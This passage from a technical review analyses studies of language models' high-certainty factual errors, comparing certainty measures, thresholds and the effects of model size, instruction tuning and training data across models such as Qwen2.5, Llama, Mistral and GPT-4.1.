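Xu and colleagues also averaged token probability, agreement and P(True) into one score and applied the same threshold rule to it, so an error doesn't need to pass on every measure. For example, a wrong answer with scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7 averages 0.9 and passes if the right answers average 0.88. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA were as follows.

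| Scores averaged | % of errors (raw) | % of errors (rank-normalised) |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) and agreement | 24.9 | 13.9 |
| P(True) and token probability | 45.7 | 15.4 |
| Agreement and token probability | 25.6 | 17.0 |
| All three | 22.7 | 12.6 |

Averaging the raw scores helps very little. The average of all three gives 22.7%, slightly more than the 20.8% for token probability alone. The average of P(True) and token probability gives nearly as high a share as P(True) alone, probably because P(True) varies more and so dominates the average. If an error had to pass on both of these measures, the share could be at most 20.8%.

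Averaging the measures reduces the count once rank normalisation has put them on one scale. The average of all three gives 12.6%, compared with 19.2% for the lowest single measure. The equivalent fall is from 20.1% to 13.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.3% to 15.6% for Mistral 7B.

The largest drop that Xu and colleagues highlight is for Qwen2.5-72B, from 71.9% under P(True) to 33.5% when they average P(True) with agreement. Much of this drop comes from using P(True) as the baseline, since agreement alone gives 41.9% for that model and token probability alone gives 23.4%.

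The lower counts suggest that many errors score high on one measure but not on another. They don't prove this, because averaging several imperfect scores usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than each score does alone, which also lowers the count.

### Whether the measures pick out the same errors

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts each answer by both the agreement between samples and what Chauhan calls token-level confidence. The study covers Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, with 500 questions from each of four datasets and five samples per question at temperature 1.

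Chauhan chose each threshold to maximise Youden's J, which is the share of wrong answers that score below the threshold (the true positive rate) minus the share of right answers that do (the false positive rate). For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, 142 of the 205 wrong answers (69%) and 58 of the 295 right ones (20%) fell below the best threshold for agreement, so J was about 0.50.

The four groups take their names from the letters of DECK: Drift, Entrenched, Confabulation and Knotted. The 205 errors divide among them as follows.

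| | High token confidence | Low token confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 35 (Entrenched) | 28 (Knotted) | 63 |
| Low agreement | 23 (Drift) | 119 (Confabulation) | 142 |
| Total | 58 | 147 | 205 |

By agreement alone, 31% of these errors count as high-certainty, and by token confidence alone, 28% do. The rates are nearly equal, but the two sets of errors differ substantially. Of the 86 errors that score high on at least one measure, only 35 score high on both. That is still about twice the 18 expected if the measures were unrelated.

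An answer is somewhat safer to trust when both measures are high. Of the 500 answers, 300 had high agreement, and 21% of those were wrong. Token confidence was high for 289 answers, of which 20% were wrong. Both measures were high for 237 answers, of which 15% were wrong.

For the other models and datasets, Chauhan gives the size of each group as a percentage of all answers, right and wrong, so the share of errors in each group can only be narrowed to a range. For example, GPT-4o got 351 of its 500 questions wrong on HaluEval, a dataset built to test for hallucinations. The two measures were both high or both low on 278 of these errors. Only 71 answers, right or wrong, were low on both, so between 207 (59%) and 278 (79%) of the errors were high on both. The same reasoning gives the other ranges below.

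| Model | Dataset | Errors in 500 answers | Measures disagree, % of errors | Both high, % of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 205 | 25 | 17 |
| Llama-3-8B | HaluEval | 412 | 33 | 29–43 |
| Llama-3-8B | SelfAware | 464 | 31 | 60–67 |
| GPT-4o | HaluEval | 351 | 21 | 59–79 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | HaluEval | 333 | 42 | 44–58 |

The 17% for TriviaQA is the most reliable of these figures. On HaluEval, Chauhan marked an answer as wrong unless it contained the exact reference text, so the errors may include correct answers worded differently. SelfAware consists of unanswerable questions, and Llama-3-8B gave an acceptable answer to only 36 of them. Neither measure separated those 36 from the rest much better than chance, so the thresholds for SelfAware are close to arbitrary.

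The groups are not meaningful for GPT-4o and Gemini on SelfAware, because the agreement measure required identical wording and gave every answer a score of zero. No threshold can divide identical scores, so all the answers ended up in the two high-agreement groups. Chauhan's figures of about 72% Entrenched and 28% Knotted therefore come entirely from the token-confidence measure.

For each model and dataset, Chauhan used the measure of each type with the highest AUROC. In seven of the 12 combinations, including Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the "token confidence" measure was P(True). The TriviaQA table therefore compares agreement to the model's assessment of its own answer, not to the probability of the answer's tokens. The threshold for P(True) was 0.996, so an answer that the model rated 99% likely to be true counted as low-confidence.

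The thresholds also depend on the data. Chauhan reset them using four fifths of the answers and applied them to the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every answer had a new label. Group sizes changed by up to 12.4 percentage points.

One of the study's checks of the four groups could not have failed, because Chauhan defined Drift and Knotted so that every error on which agreement and token confidence disagree falls into one of them. Chauhan acknowledges this and relies on two other checks.

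One of these uses a separate language model to judge each answer. If the agreement score misses repeated errors, it and the judge should disagree mainly about errors with high agreement. This was true for Llama-3-8B on PopQA, where such errors made up 72% of the disagreements. For GPT-4o on the same dataset, however, 70% of the disagreements were in the Confabulation group, where the agreement score flagged the error and the judge missed it. Chauhan counts this as support for the scheme, but it looks more like evidence of the judge's weaknesses.

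The remaining check is whether answers to different kinds of question fall in the groups that Chauhan predicted. For example, 87% of Llama-3-8B's answers about the most popular PopQA subjects were in the Entrenched group. But this figure includes right answers, which tend to score high on both measures and are probably more common for popular subjects. It is therefore weak evidence about errors, and it is based on only 45 questions.

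### Very small models

Token-based and sample-based measures seem to diverge most in models of about a billion parameters or fewer. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) paired small models with larger ones and tested each pair on five sets of multiple-choice or yes/no questions. In 32 of the 35 combinations, the small model's average token entropy was below 0.01 bits, and it was near zero for both right and wrong answers.

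Mudgal set the threshold for certainty much as Xu and colleagues did, at the average entropy of the model's right answers, which was about zero. Token entropy therefore couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy over five samples often could, because many of the wrong answers varied between samples. This study is the source of the Qwen 0.5B answer described earlier, which had zero token entropy but four different letters in five samples.

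Under the same settings, the two scores should not conflict this much, and Mudgal doesn't explain why they do. Averaging over a long response could hide some uncertainty, but not enough to explain the conflict, because 1.9 bits of uncertainty about the letter would still average 0.016 bits over 120 tokens. The 35 combinations are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the seven pairs contain only four different small models, and each combination used 20 to 50 questions.

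Other work gives partial support. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) found that on synthetic arithmetic problems, a small model's token confidence did worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while disagreement between its sampled answers tracked the errors. But a simple rule based on the number of digits and operations in the problem worked as well as disagreement. Small models also don't always have near-zero token entropy. On MMLU-Pro, Karmakar and Chatterjee's models of 3 to 8 billion parameters often spread their probability over several options.

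The wrong answers of very small models don't always vary either. Gemma3-1B, one of the four in Mudgal's study, had near-zero semantic and token entropy but got between 35% and 60% of the questions wrong, depending on the dataset. Most of its errors would count as high-certainty under either measure.

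## Experiments in which the model is shown to know the right answer

A model may be certain of a wrong answer because it never learned the right one, or it may be certain of a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right. The counts so far mix these cases. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, published in November 2025, Simhi and colleagues looked only at questions a model could consistently answer correctly. They call the high-certainty errors on these questions CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". *HACK*, by a larger team with the same lead author, applies the same design to more prompts and gives the fullest counts. The hydrochloric acid answer described earlier is a CHOKE error.

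### Testing what the model knows

For *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues drew 30,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and kept only those with answers of at most five tokens, so the counts apply to names, dates and other short answers. They gave each model three solved examples and then had it answer every question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. They treated a question as one the model knows if all six answers matched the answer key exactly.

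Mistral 7B got 64.6% of the TriviaQA questions right all six times and 31.8% wrong all six times. The researchers excluded the remaining 3.6%, which had mixed results. Mixed results were similarly rare for the other models and on Natural Questions, where each model got about a third of the questions right every time.

Six correct answers are good evidence that a model can produce the right answer, but they don't mean that it was close to certain. A probability of 0.80 at temperature 1 can rise to 0.94 at temperature 0.5, and five samples will then all be right 74% of the time. Such questions can't be very common, or more would have fallen in between. They could still matter, because only a small share of the known questions got wrong answers in the next step.

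The researchers acknowledge that a model can encode a fact and still consistently fail to state it, so some of the questions they set aside as unknown after six wrong answers may belong in the study.

### Changing the text before the question

The next step keeps the question and changes the text in front of it. *HACK* has four groups of prefaces:

- "Truthful" prefaces ask for accuracy, for example "Deliver answers that are both truthful and exact."
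- "Persona" prefaces are requests in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother.
- "Realistic" prefaces are mostly ordinary requests for help, such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?", or instructions to a knowledgeable assistant.
- The "Alice-Bob" preface is a story with deliberate spelling mistakes, in which Bob, the weaker of two students, needs only half marks to pass a test.

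Llama 3.1 8B, for example, changed its answer on Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate". The table shows how often each model answered incorrectly when it knew the right answer.

| Model | Dataset | Known, % of questions | Truthful: errors, % of known | Persona: errors, % of known | Realistic: errors, % of known | Alice-Bob: errors, % of known |
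|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 66.0 | 5.32 | 4.85 | 5.21 | 6.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 30.8 | 11.86 | 12.57 | 10.59 | 13.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 67.1 | 3.97 | 4.05 | 3.73 | 4.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 34.5 | 8.24 | 8.97 | 7.07 | 8.98 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 64.6 | 4.94 | 5.93 | 4.94 | 6.38 |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 31.1 | 9.67 | 12.52 | 9.16 | 12.32 |

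The models got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the questions whose answers they knew wrong. The Alice-Bob story, a preface that excuses poor answers, caused only a few more errors than the ordinary requests, so most of the errors don't depend on it.

Some of the errors may not depend on the preface, because the knowledge test used three solved examples and the new prompts contain only one. When the researchers varied the settings of the knowledge test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, two versions typically put 92% to 94% of the questions in the same category. Removing all the examples lowered that agreement to about 80%. Testing a prompt with one example and no preface would show how many of the errors come from the missing examples.

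The prefaces are also somewhat artificial. Four graduate students rated five of them for neutrality on a scale from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The average was 2.56, compared with 3.60 for jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety rules. The researchers found similar requests for help in logs of real chatbot conversations, but they still list inducing these errors as a main limitation of their study. Errors that arise in ordinary use may have other causes.

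The error rate for any one preface understates how many known questions the model can get wrong. The researchers compared the errors from different groups of prefaces using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For the same model, the similarity ranged from 29% to 47%. If two prefaces each cause errors on 5% of known questions and the similarity is 40%, the model gets about 7.1% of known questions wrong under at least one preface.

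### The certainty threshold

Simhi and colleagues score each new error by first-token probability, the gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy (ten samples at temperature 1). They then choose the threshold t that minimises

(number of wrong answers with certainty above t) + (number of right answers with certainty below t).

Before doing this, they sample equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This matters because right answers are far more common. An early version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* by Simhi and colleagues reports that, with the schoolchild's preface, Mistral 7B gave 18,916 right answers and 691 wrong ones on the known TriviaQA questions, or about 27 to 1.

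Suppose a threshold of 0.5 leaves 20% of wrong answers above it and 15% of right answers below it, while a threshold of 0.3 leaves 45% and 5%. The rule minimises the total number of these answers. With 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, the total is 35 at 0.5 and 50 at 0.3, so the rule picks 0.5, and 20% of the errors count as certain. With 100 wrong answers and 2,700 right ones, the totals are 425 and 180, so the rule picks 0.3, and 45% of the errors count as certain.

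The researchers want to show that high-certainty errors exist, and they call their approach conservative because the rule reduces the number they find. It treats every such error as a misclassification to be minimised, and using equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers raises the threshold. In their initial tests, the natural ratio gave lower thresholds and more high-certainty errors. With equal numbers, the rule is equivalent to maximising Youden's J, which is how Chauhan set the thresholds in *DECK*.

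A conservative threshold in this sense can still be low. For Mistral 7B with the schoolchild's preface on TriviaQA, it was a first-token probability of about 0.5. The early version also lists one high-certainty error per model on Natural Questions. The first-token probabilities of these errors are 0.89 to 0.99 for the instruction-tuned models, but only 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49 for the three models without instruction tuning. In the error with a probability of 0.49, Mistral gave "mutation" as the term for a random change in the genetics of a small population (the right answer is genetic drift). The three low-probability answers look much more certain when measured by semantic entropy, which was at or near zero for each.

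### The share of errors above the threshold

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found that 9% to 43% of errors on known questions were made with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The table gives some of these results, each averaged over seven kinds of realistic preface, which here include the Alice-Bob story.

| Model | Dataset | Certain by token probability, % of errors on known questions | Certain by semantic entropy, % of errors on known questions |
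|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 17.6 | 11.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 39.6 | 20.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | TriviaQA | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Natural Questions | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | TriviaQA | 27.4 | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Natural Questions | 30.1 | 19.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | TriviaQA | 24.8 | 20.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Natural Questions | 28.7 | 24.0 |

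The choice of measure matters most for Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, where token probability gives a share twice as large as semantic entropy does. The probability gap between the top two tokens gives nearly the same results as token probability, within 2.5 points for both Mistral models and Gemma Instruct.

First-token probability can overstate certainty, because several answers may begin with the same token. A model that splits its probability between New York and New Jersey could give "New" a probability close to 1. The researchers found that high-certainty errors start with shorter tokens than low-certainty ones, which fits this explanation. But the pattern also held when certainty was measured by semantic entropy, so shared first tokens can't fully explain it, and the researchers don't settle on a cause.

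Exact-match marking probably inflates the share too. Two of the six examples in the early version look like right answers. Gemma changed its answer from "biodiversity" to "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, and the second term is arguably better. When asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, its instruction-tuned version changed its answer from June Lockhart to Molly Parker, who has the role in the remake.

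*HACK* checked 40 random errors by hand and found only one that was essentially correct. Before measuring certainty, it also removed 10% to 45% of the errors with filters for synonyms, shared word stems and similar problems. Still, a model is often certain of a right answer that the answer key omits, so right answers marked wrong are probably more common among high-certainty errors than among errors in general.

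### How many questions this amounts to

The 9% to 43% range is a share of the errors on known questions, and those errors are rare. The table shows the calculation for Mistral 7B, using token probability and the realistic prefaces.

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions, % of all questions | 64.6 | 31.1 |
| Errors, % of known questions | 4.94 | 9.16 |
| High-certainty errors, % of those errors | 17.6 | 39.6 |
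| High-certainty errors, % of known questions | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| High-certainty errors, % of all questions | 0.6 | 1.1 |

On TriviaQA, 4.94% × 17.6% is about 0.9% of known questions, and multiplying by 64.6% gives about 0.6% of all questions. The 17.6% figure thus corresponds to about one question in 180. Even on Natural Questions, where the share of errors is close to the top of the range, the result is only about one in 90.

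These products are approximate because the error rates and the certainty shares come from different sets of questions, and the filters applied only to the second set. The early version's counts allow a rough check. With the schoolchild's preface, Mistral got 691 of 19,607 known TriviaQA questions wrong (3.5%), and about 20% of these errors passed the threshold. That is 0.7% of known questions, close to the 0.9% above.

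The same counts give a rough error rate among high-certainty answers. About 138 of the 691 wrong answers were high-certainty. If at least half of the 18,916 right answers were also high-certainty, fewer than 1.5% of the high-certainty answers were wrong. A user can therefore usually trust a high-certainty answer to a question whose answer the model knows, but has no easy way to tell which questions those are.

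The 0.6% also leaves out any high-certainty errors on questions that the model doesn't know. Mistral got 31.8% of the TriviaQA questions wrong in all six trials, while its errors on known questions come to about 3.2% of all questions. The experiment therefore covers roughly a tenth of the model's errors on TriviaQA and about 4% of its errors on Natural Questions. Xu and colleagues found that about a fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's errors were certain by token probability. If the same share of Mistral's errors on unknown questions were certain, they would add high-certainty errors on more than 6% of all TriviaQA questions. Most high-certainty errors would then be on questions that the model doesn't know.

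### Whether the same errors stay certain

Some errors will score above any threshold by chance, because certainty scores are noisy. If noise were the whole explanation, an error that scored as certain with one preface would be no more likely than any other error to score as certain with another preface. Simhi and colleagues tested this by calculating the Jaccard similarity between the high-certainty errors from each pair of prefaces. They compared it with the similarity between random subsets of the same size, which they drew from the errors 10,000 times.

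For Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, the similarity was 36.6% when certainty was measured by token probability, compared with 5.5% for the random subsets. If each preface produced 100 high-certainty errors, about 54 would be on the same questions, compared with about 10 by chance. With semantic entropy, the figures were 15.4% and 3.4%. The similarity was well above chance for all six models on both datasets (p < 0.008).

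High-certainty errors might overlap only because they tend to be on questions that the model gets wrong with any preface. To check this, the researchers repeated the test using only the questions that Mistral got wrong with both the schoolchild's preface and the Alice-Bob story. The similarity by token probability was still 51.9%, compared with 10.0% for random subsets.

This is strong evidence that these errors are not pure noise. The researchers also describe them as a distinct subset, but the evidence for that is weaker because the least certain errors overlap as well. The table compares the schoolchild's preface with the Alice-Bob story on TriviaQA, by token probability.

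| Model | Most certain errors, similarity % | Least certain errors, similarity % | Random subsets, similarity % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.2 | 22.6 | 5.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 36.5 | 14.4 | 8.0 |

If each question had its own typical level of certainty, and the preface shifted it only a little, the most certain errors would overlap across prefaces more than chance, and so would the least certain ones. This could explain most of the result for Mistral 7B. The evidence for a distinct group is stronger in the instruction-tuned version, whose most certain errors overlap far more than its least certain ones. Right answers marked as wrong would also increase the overlap, because a model that is certain of "species richness" with one preface will probably give the same answer with another.

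### Checking for the knowledge inside the model

Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the six trials identify what a model knows. They used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes an answer. Steering adds no facts, so if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model probably had the information already.

The researchers first recorded the model's activity at the last token of right answers and of wrong answers. They averaged each set to get two vectors (lists of numbers), F for right answers and H for wrong ones. During new answers, they replaced the activity E with

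E′ = E + α(F − H),

where α sets the strength and was 5 in the main experiments. They applied this at 48 attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from one token to another, choosing the heads whose activity best separated right answers from wrong ones. They calculated separate vectors for errors on known and unknown questions and tested them on answers that they had not used to calculate them.

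| Dataset | Errors corrected, known questions (%) | Errors corrected, unknown questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 13–21 | 5–7 |
| Natural Questions | 7–23 | 2–7 |

The ranges cover three models and four groups of prefaces. Steering corrected more errors on known questions in every combination, and it turned at most 7% of right answers into wrong ones.

These results support the division into known and unknown questions on average, but they are weak evidence about individual questions. Steering failed to correct roughly four in five errors on known questions, and it corrected a few on questions whose answers the model had supposedly never learned. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that almost any disturbance might restore the right answer to a known question, since that answer ranked first in a slightly different prompt. Adding random vectors of the same size would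 show how much of the effect depends on the direction of the change.

The steering results also cover all errors on known questions, whether or not the model was certain, so they don't show that the knowledge is equally easy to recover when the model is certain of the wrong answer.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) tests for knowledge by checking whether the right answer already has a substantial share of the probability when the model commits to an answer. The method adds up the probabilities of tokens that express the same answer. The right answer had a substantial share in 16% to 47% of the errors made by instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. The method needs no second prompt, so it avoids the problems with artificial prefaces and missing examples.

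However, it picks out a different set of errors. If the right answer has a probability of 0.30, the wrong one can have at most 0.70. That would pass the threshold of about 0.5 for Mistral 7B, but ten samples at temperature 1 would all give the wrong answer less than 3% of the time, so many of these errors should vary when a user repeats the question. A model that gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.98 can give the right answer at most 0.02, even if it knows the right answer.

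## How the share changes with model size and training

Larger models usually get fewer factual questions wrong, but they may make their remaining errors with equal or greater certainty. Tan and colleagues tested this with nine instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. They counted an error as self-consistent only if it appeared in all 15 samples.

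### Self-consistent errors from 1 to 72 billion parameters

As the models got larger, the number of varying errors fell markedly, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. The paper plots these counts but doesn't list them, so it shows the trend without giving a percentage for each model size.

If the number of self-consistent errors stays the same while other errors disappear, self-consistent errors make up a larger share of all errors, even though users encounter them as often as before.

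The number of self-consistent errors can stay the same as models grow, even if the errors occur on different questions. A large model might correct 60 of a small model's 100 self-consistent errors but repeat a wrong answer to each of 60 other questions, where the small model's answers had varied. Researchers would have to track individual questions across the model sizes in one family to find out whether the same errors persist.

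Tan and colleagues compared individual questions across two model families. They conclude from the 9.6% overlap between Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 70B that self-consistent errors are mostly specific to one model. This is reasonable, but the overlap should be compared with what chance would produce. If Llama made self-consistent errors on 5% of all the questions, two unrelated models would overlap on about 5% by chance, and on fewer if the wrong answers also had to match. An overlap of 9.6% would then be low but still well above chance.

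The strictness of the rule probably affects the trend as well. If a larger model raises the probability of a given wrong answer from 0.90 to 0.97, the chance that all 15 samples repeat it rises from 21% to 63%, so many errors that used to vary between samples will count as self-consistent. If the rule required only a majority of samples to agree, the count would barely change.

The Llama series also mixes versions, since the two smaller models are Llama 3.2 and the two larger ones are Llama 3.1. The Qwen series is a better test of the effect of size because all five models belong to one generation.

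### When the share rises and the number falls

Xu and colleagues give exact figures for two pairs of models. Under their agreement measure, an error is high-certainty if its sample agreement is above the average for the model's right answers. The table converts their percentages to errors per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Dataset | All errors | High-agreement errors | Other errors | High-agreement, % of errors |
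|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 288 | 58 | 230 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | TriviaQA | 174 | 92 | 82 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 398 | 128 | 270 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | TriviaQA | 247 | 104 | 143 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 453 | 111 | 342 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Natural Questions | 391 | 220 | 171 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 618 | 194 | 424 | 31.5 |
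| Qwen2.5 72B | Natural Questions | 492 | 107 | 385 | 21.7 |

In both families, high-agreement errors make up a larger share of the larger model's errors on TriviaQA, but their number rises from 58 to 92 for Llama and falls from 128 to 104 for Qwen. The number is proportional to the share multiplied by the error rate, so it falls when the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the share grows. For Qwen, the share grows by a factor of 1.31 and the error rate shrinks to 0.62 of the smaller model's, so the number changes by a factor of 0.81. For Llama, the factors are 2.65 and 0.60, which multiply to about 1.6.

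The Llama pair changes version as well as size, from 3.1 to 3.3, so differences in training could account for some of that jump.

On Natural Questions, Llama's share more than doubles again, but Qwen's falls from 31.5% to 21.7%. Qwen's fall depends on how one sets the threshold. After rank normalisation, its share rises slightly instead, from 31.5% to 34.9%.

Ties are a likely reason for the conflict, because agreement can take only a few values. With ten samples, errors with an agreement of 0.9 or 1.0 count if the right answers average 0.89, but only unanimous errors count if the right answers average 0.91. A tiny change in that average can remove every error with an agreement of 0.9 from the count. Llama's rise on TriviaQA is less likely to be due to ties, since ranking leaves both of its figures unchanged.

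The trend also depends on the measure of certainty. The next table compares the small and large models on TriviaQA, using raw scores throughout.

| Measure | Llama 8B → 70B, % of errors | Llama, % of answers | Qwen 7B → 72B, % of errors | Qwen, % of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 25.5 → 32.2 | 7.3 → 5.6 | 20.8 → 23.4 | 8.3 → 5.8 |
| Sample agreement | 20.1 → 53.2 | 5.8 → 9.2 | 32.1 → 41.9 | 12.8 → 10.4 |
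| P(True) | 35.3 → 77.8 | 10.2 → 13.5 | 48.6 → 71.9 | 19.4 → 17.8 |
| Stated confidence, with the answer | 62.0 → 38.8 | 17.8 → 6.7 | 77.8 → 29.8 | 31.0 → 7.4 |
| Stated confidence, second prompt | 69.1 → 67.9 | 19.9 → 11.8 | 76.7 → 28.1 | 30.6 → 7.0 |

When certainty is measured by agreement or P(True), high-certainty errors make up a clearly larger share of the big models' errors than of the small models'. When it is measured by token probability, the share rises only slightly, and for Qwen the rise disappears after ranking (22.8% to 22.7%). The share falls when certainty is measured by stated confidence, probably because the small models' stated confidence is high and nearly the same for every answer. High-certainty errors make up a smaller share of all the big models' answers in eight of the ten comparisons, and both exceptions involve Llama.

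### Three sizes of GPT-4.1

OpenAI sells GPT-4.1 in three sizes, called nano, mini and GPT-4.1, but doesn't publish their parameter counts. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tests all three on GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice benchmark, sampling each question 50 times at temperature 1. It counts agreement of at least 80% as high and reports the error rate among high-agreement answers. Its figures can also be used to calculate high-agreement errors as a share of all answers and as a share of all errors. For the full GPT-4.1, 77% of answers had high agreement and 48% of those were wrong, so high-agreement errors made up 37% of all answers (0.77 × 0.48). The majority answer was wrong on 52% of questions, so 71% of the wrong majority answers had high agreement (37/52).

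| Comparison | Model | Wrong, % of answers | High agreement, % of answers | Wrong, % of high-agreement answers | High-agreement errors, % of answers | High-agreement errors, % of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano and mini | Nano | 60 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 42 |
| Nano and mini | Mini | 49 | 67 | 43 | 29 | 59 |
| Mini and full | Mini | 48 | 62 | 36 | 22 | 47 |
| Mini and full | Full | 52 | 77 | 48 | 37 | 71 |

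Mini appears twice because different people ran the two comparisons with different prompts. Those differences alone moved its share of errors from 47% to 59%, so small differences between rows mean little. The change from mini to the full model is larger, and all three quantities rise. The full model's answers were more consistent but not more often correct.

The data came from 53 participants in a graduate course who wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. A smaller rerun with fixed versions, 48 questions and 20 samples gave similar results. The full model reached 80% agreement on 81% of questions and mini on 63%, but each got 48% right. An exploratory check on three Claude models also found overconfidence in the frontier model.

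The increase doesn't appear on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Mean agreement was 0.46 for both mini and the full model. The paper's test with shuffled options showed that part of the agreement on GPQA comes from a preference for certain option positions, which can't affect open numerical answers.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found a related pattern in medicine. In 440 combinations of model and medical concept, models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more prone to known medical mistakes, after adjusting for their benchmark scores. Within a single model, though, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. The result doesn't count repeated errors, but it is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency.

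### Consistency under rewording and errors in longer answers

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that larger models also change their answers less when someone rewords the question, based on six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four datasets. The figures combine right and wrong answers. If right answers are more stable than wrong ones, a model that gets more questions right will look more consistent even if its errors are no more stable.

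Most of these tests use short answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied longer responses by comparing a model with a stronger one, token by token. At each position, the disagreement δ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token minus the logarithm of the probability that the stronger model gives it. The average of δ² then splits into two parts:

mean(δ²) = (mean δ)² + variance(δ).

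The model's own entropy appears only in the first part, so a detector based on it gets no direct information about the second. As model size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the second part grew from 31% to 49% of the total. These are shares of squared disagreement, so the 49% does not measure the share of errors that are high-certainty. Like the agreement results, though, the trend suggests that a model's own uncertainty is a less reliable sign of error in larger models.

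### Base models and instruction-tuned models

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions. They looked at errors on questions that each model could answer correctly. About 20% of these errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or higher in the base version of Mistral 7B, while about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher in the instruction-tuned version.

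A fixed cut-off will therefore let through a larger share of the tuned model's errors than of the base model's. If a developer accepts every answer with a probability above 0.9, about a fifth of the tuned model's errors pass. The base model's share is probably much lower, because only about a fifth of its errors have a probability above 0.5.

The results change when each model has its own threshold. Measured by first-token probability, the share of errors made with high certainty is then higher for the tuned Mistral than for the base version on TriviaQA, but lower on Natural Questions. Measured by semantic entropy, it is higher on both datasets. Tuning can raise the probabilities of right answers too, which raises the threshold and can lower the count of high-certainty errors even when the errors have become more certain.

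Simhi and colleagues connect their result to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which described worse calibration after post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning and training on human feedback. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.80. A model can also be badly calibrated because it is too cautious, so worse calibration doesn't by itself mean more high-certainty errors, but here the two findings are consistent.

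In a comparison of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, the larger model's errors were about as certain as the smaller one's, or slightly more so. The comparison includes only questions each model had the knowledge to answer, so it doesn't measure how size affects the many errors that come from missing knowledge.

### What repeated falsehoods in training data do

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of their training data. Xu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment by fine-tuning on questions about fictional entities, so the model couldn't already know the answers. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the correct answers with false ones. They also varied the share of false answers to a question that were identical, from 25% to 100%.

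The rate of high-certainty errors rose quickly with the proportion of false data when the false answers were mostly identical, but rose more slowly, and in some conditions fell, when they varied. A model trained repeatedly on one falsehood can learn to give it a high probability, whereas training on many conflicting falsehoods spreads the probability among them. This would explain why a model repeats a common misconception.

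Even when all the training answers were correct, the researchers found 206 high-certainty errors among 30,271 facts, or about 0.7%. For each error, the training data contained an average of 27 other examples with a similar question and the same answer the model wrongly gave. When the researchers removed similar examples and retrained the model, the error rate fell from 6.8% to 3.8%, and the high-certainty share of errors fell from 9.9% to 3.8%.

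This supports the idea that similar facts interfere with each other, but part of the improvement may come from an easier test. The rule removed every example that closely resembled one of the 206 questions. Taken literally, it would have removed the 206 questions too, since each closely resembles itself, and the description is unclear about which questions the second model had to answer. In a separate run on correct data, high-certainty errors also became rarer as training went on.

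Training a model to decline questions can lower the number of high-certainty errors while raising their share of the remaining errors. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, setting the target to "I don't know" wherever the model had been wrong. When half the targets were "I don't know", Llama 3.1 8B declined 72.7% of the questions on which it had made high-certainty errors and 91.3% of those on which it had made other errors.

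Suppose 25.5 of every 100 errors were high-certainty before this training, which is the share measured by token probability. About 7.0 of them would remain, along with 6.5 of the other 74.5. High-certainty errors would then make up about 52% of all errors, double their earlier share, although their number would have fallen by almost three quarters. The model also became too cautious, declining 56.9% of all questions when it had originally got only 28.8% wrong.

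### Switching reasoning on and off

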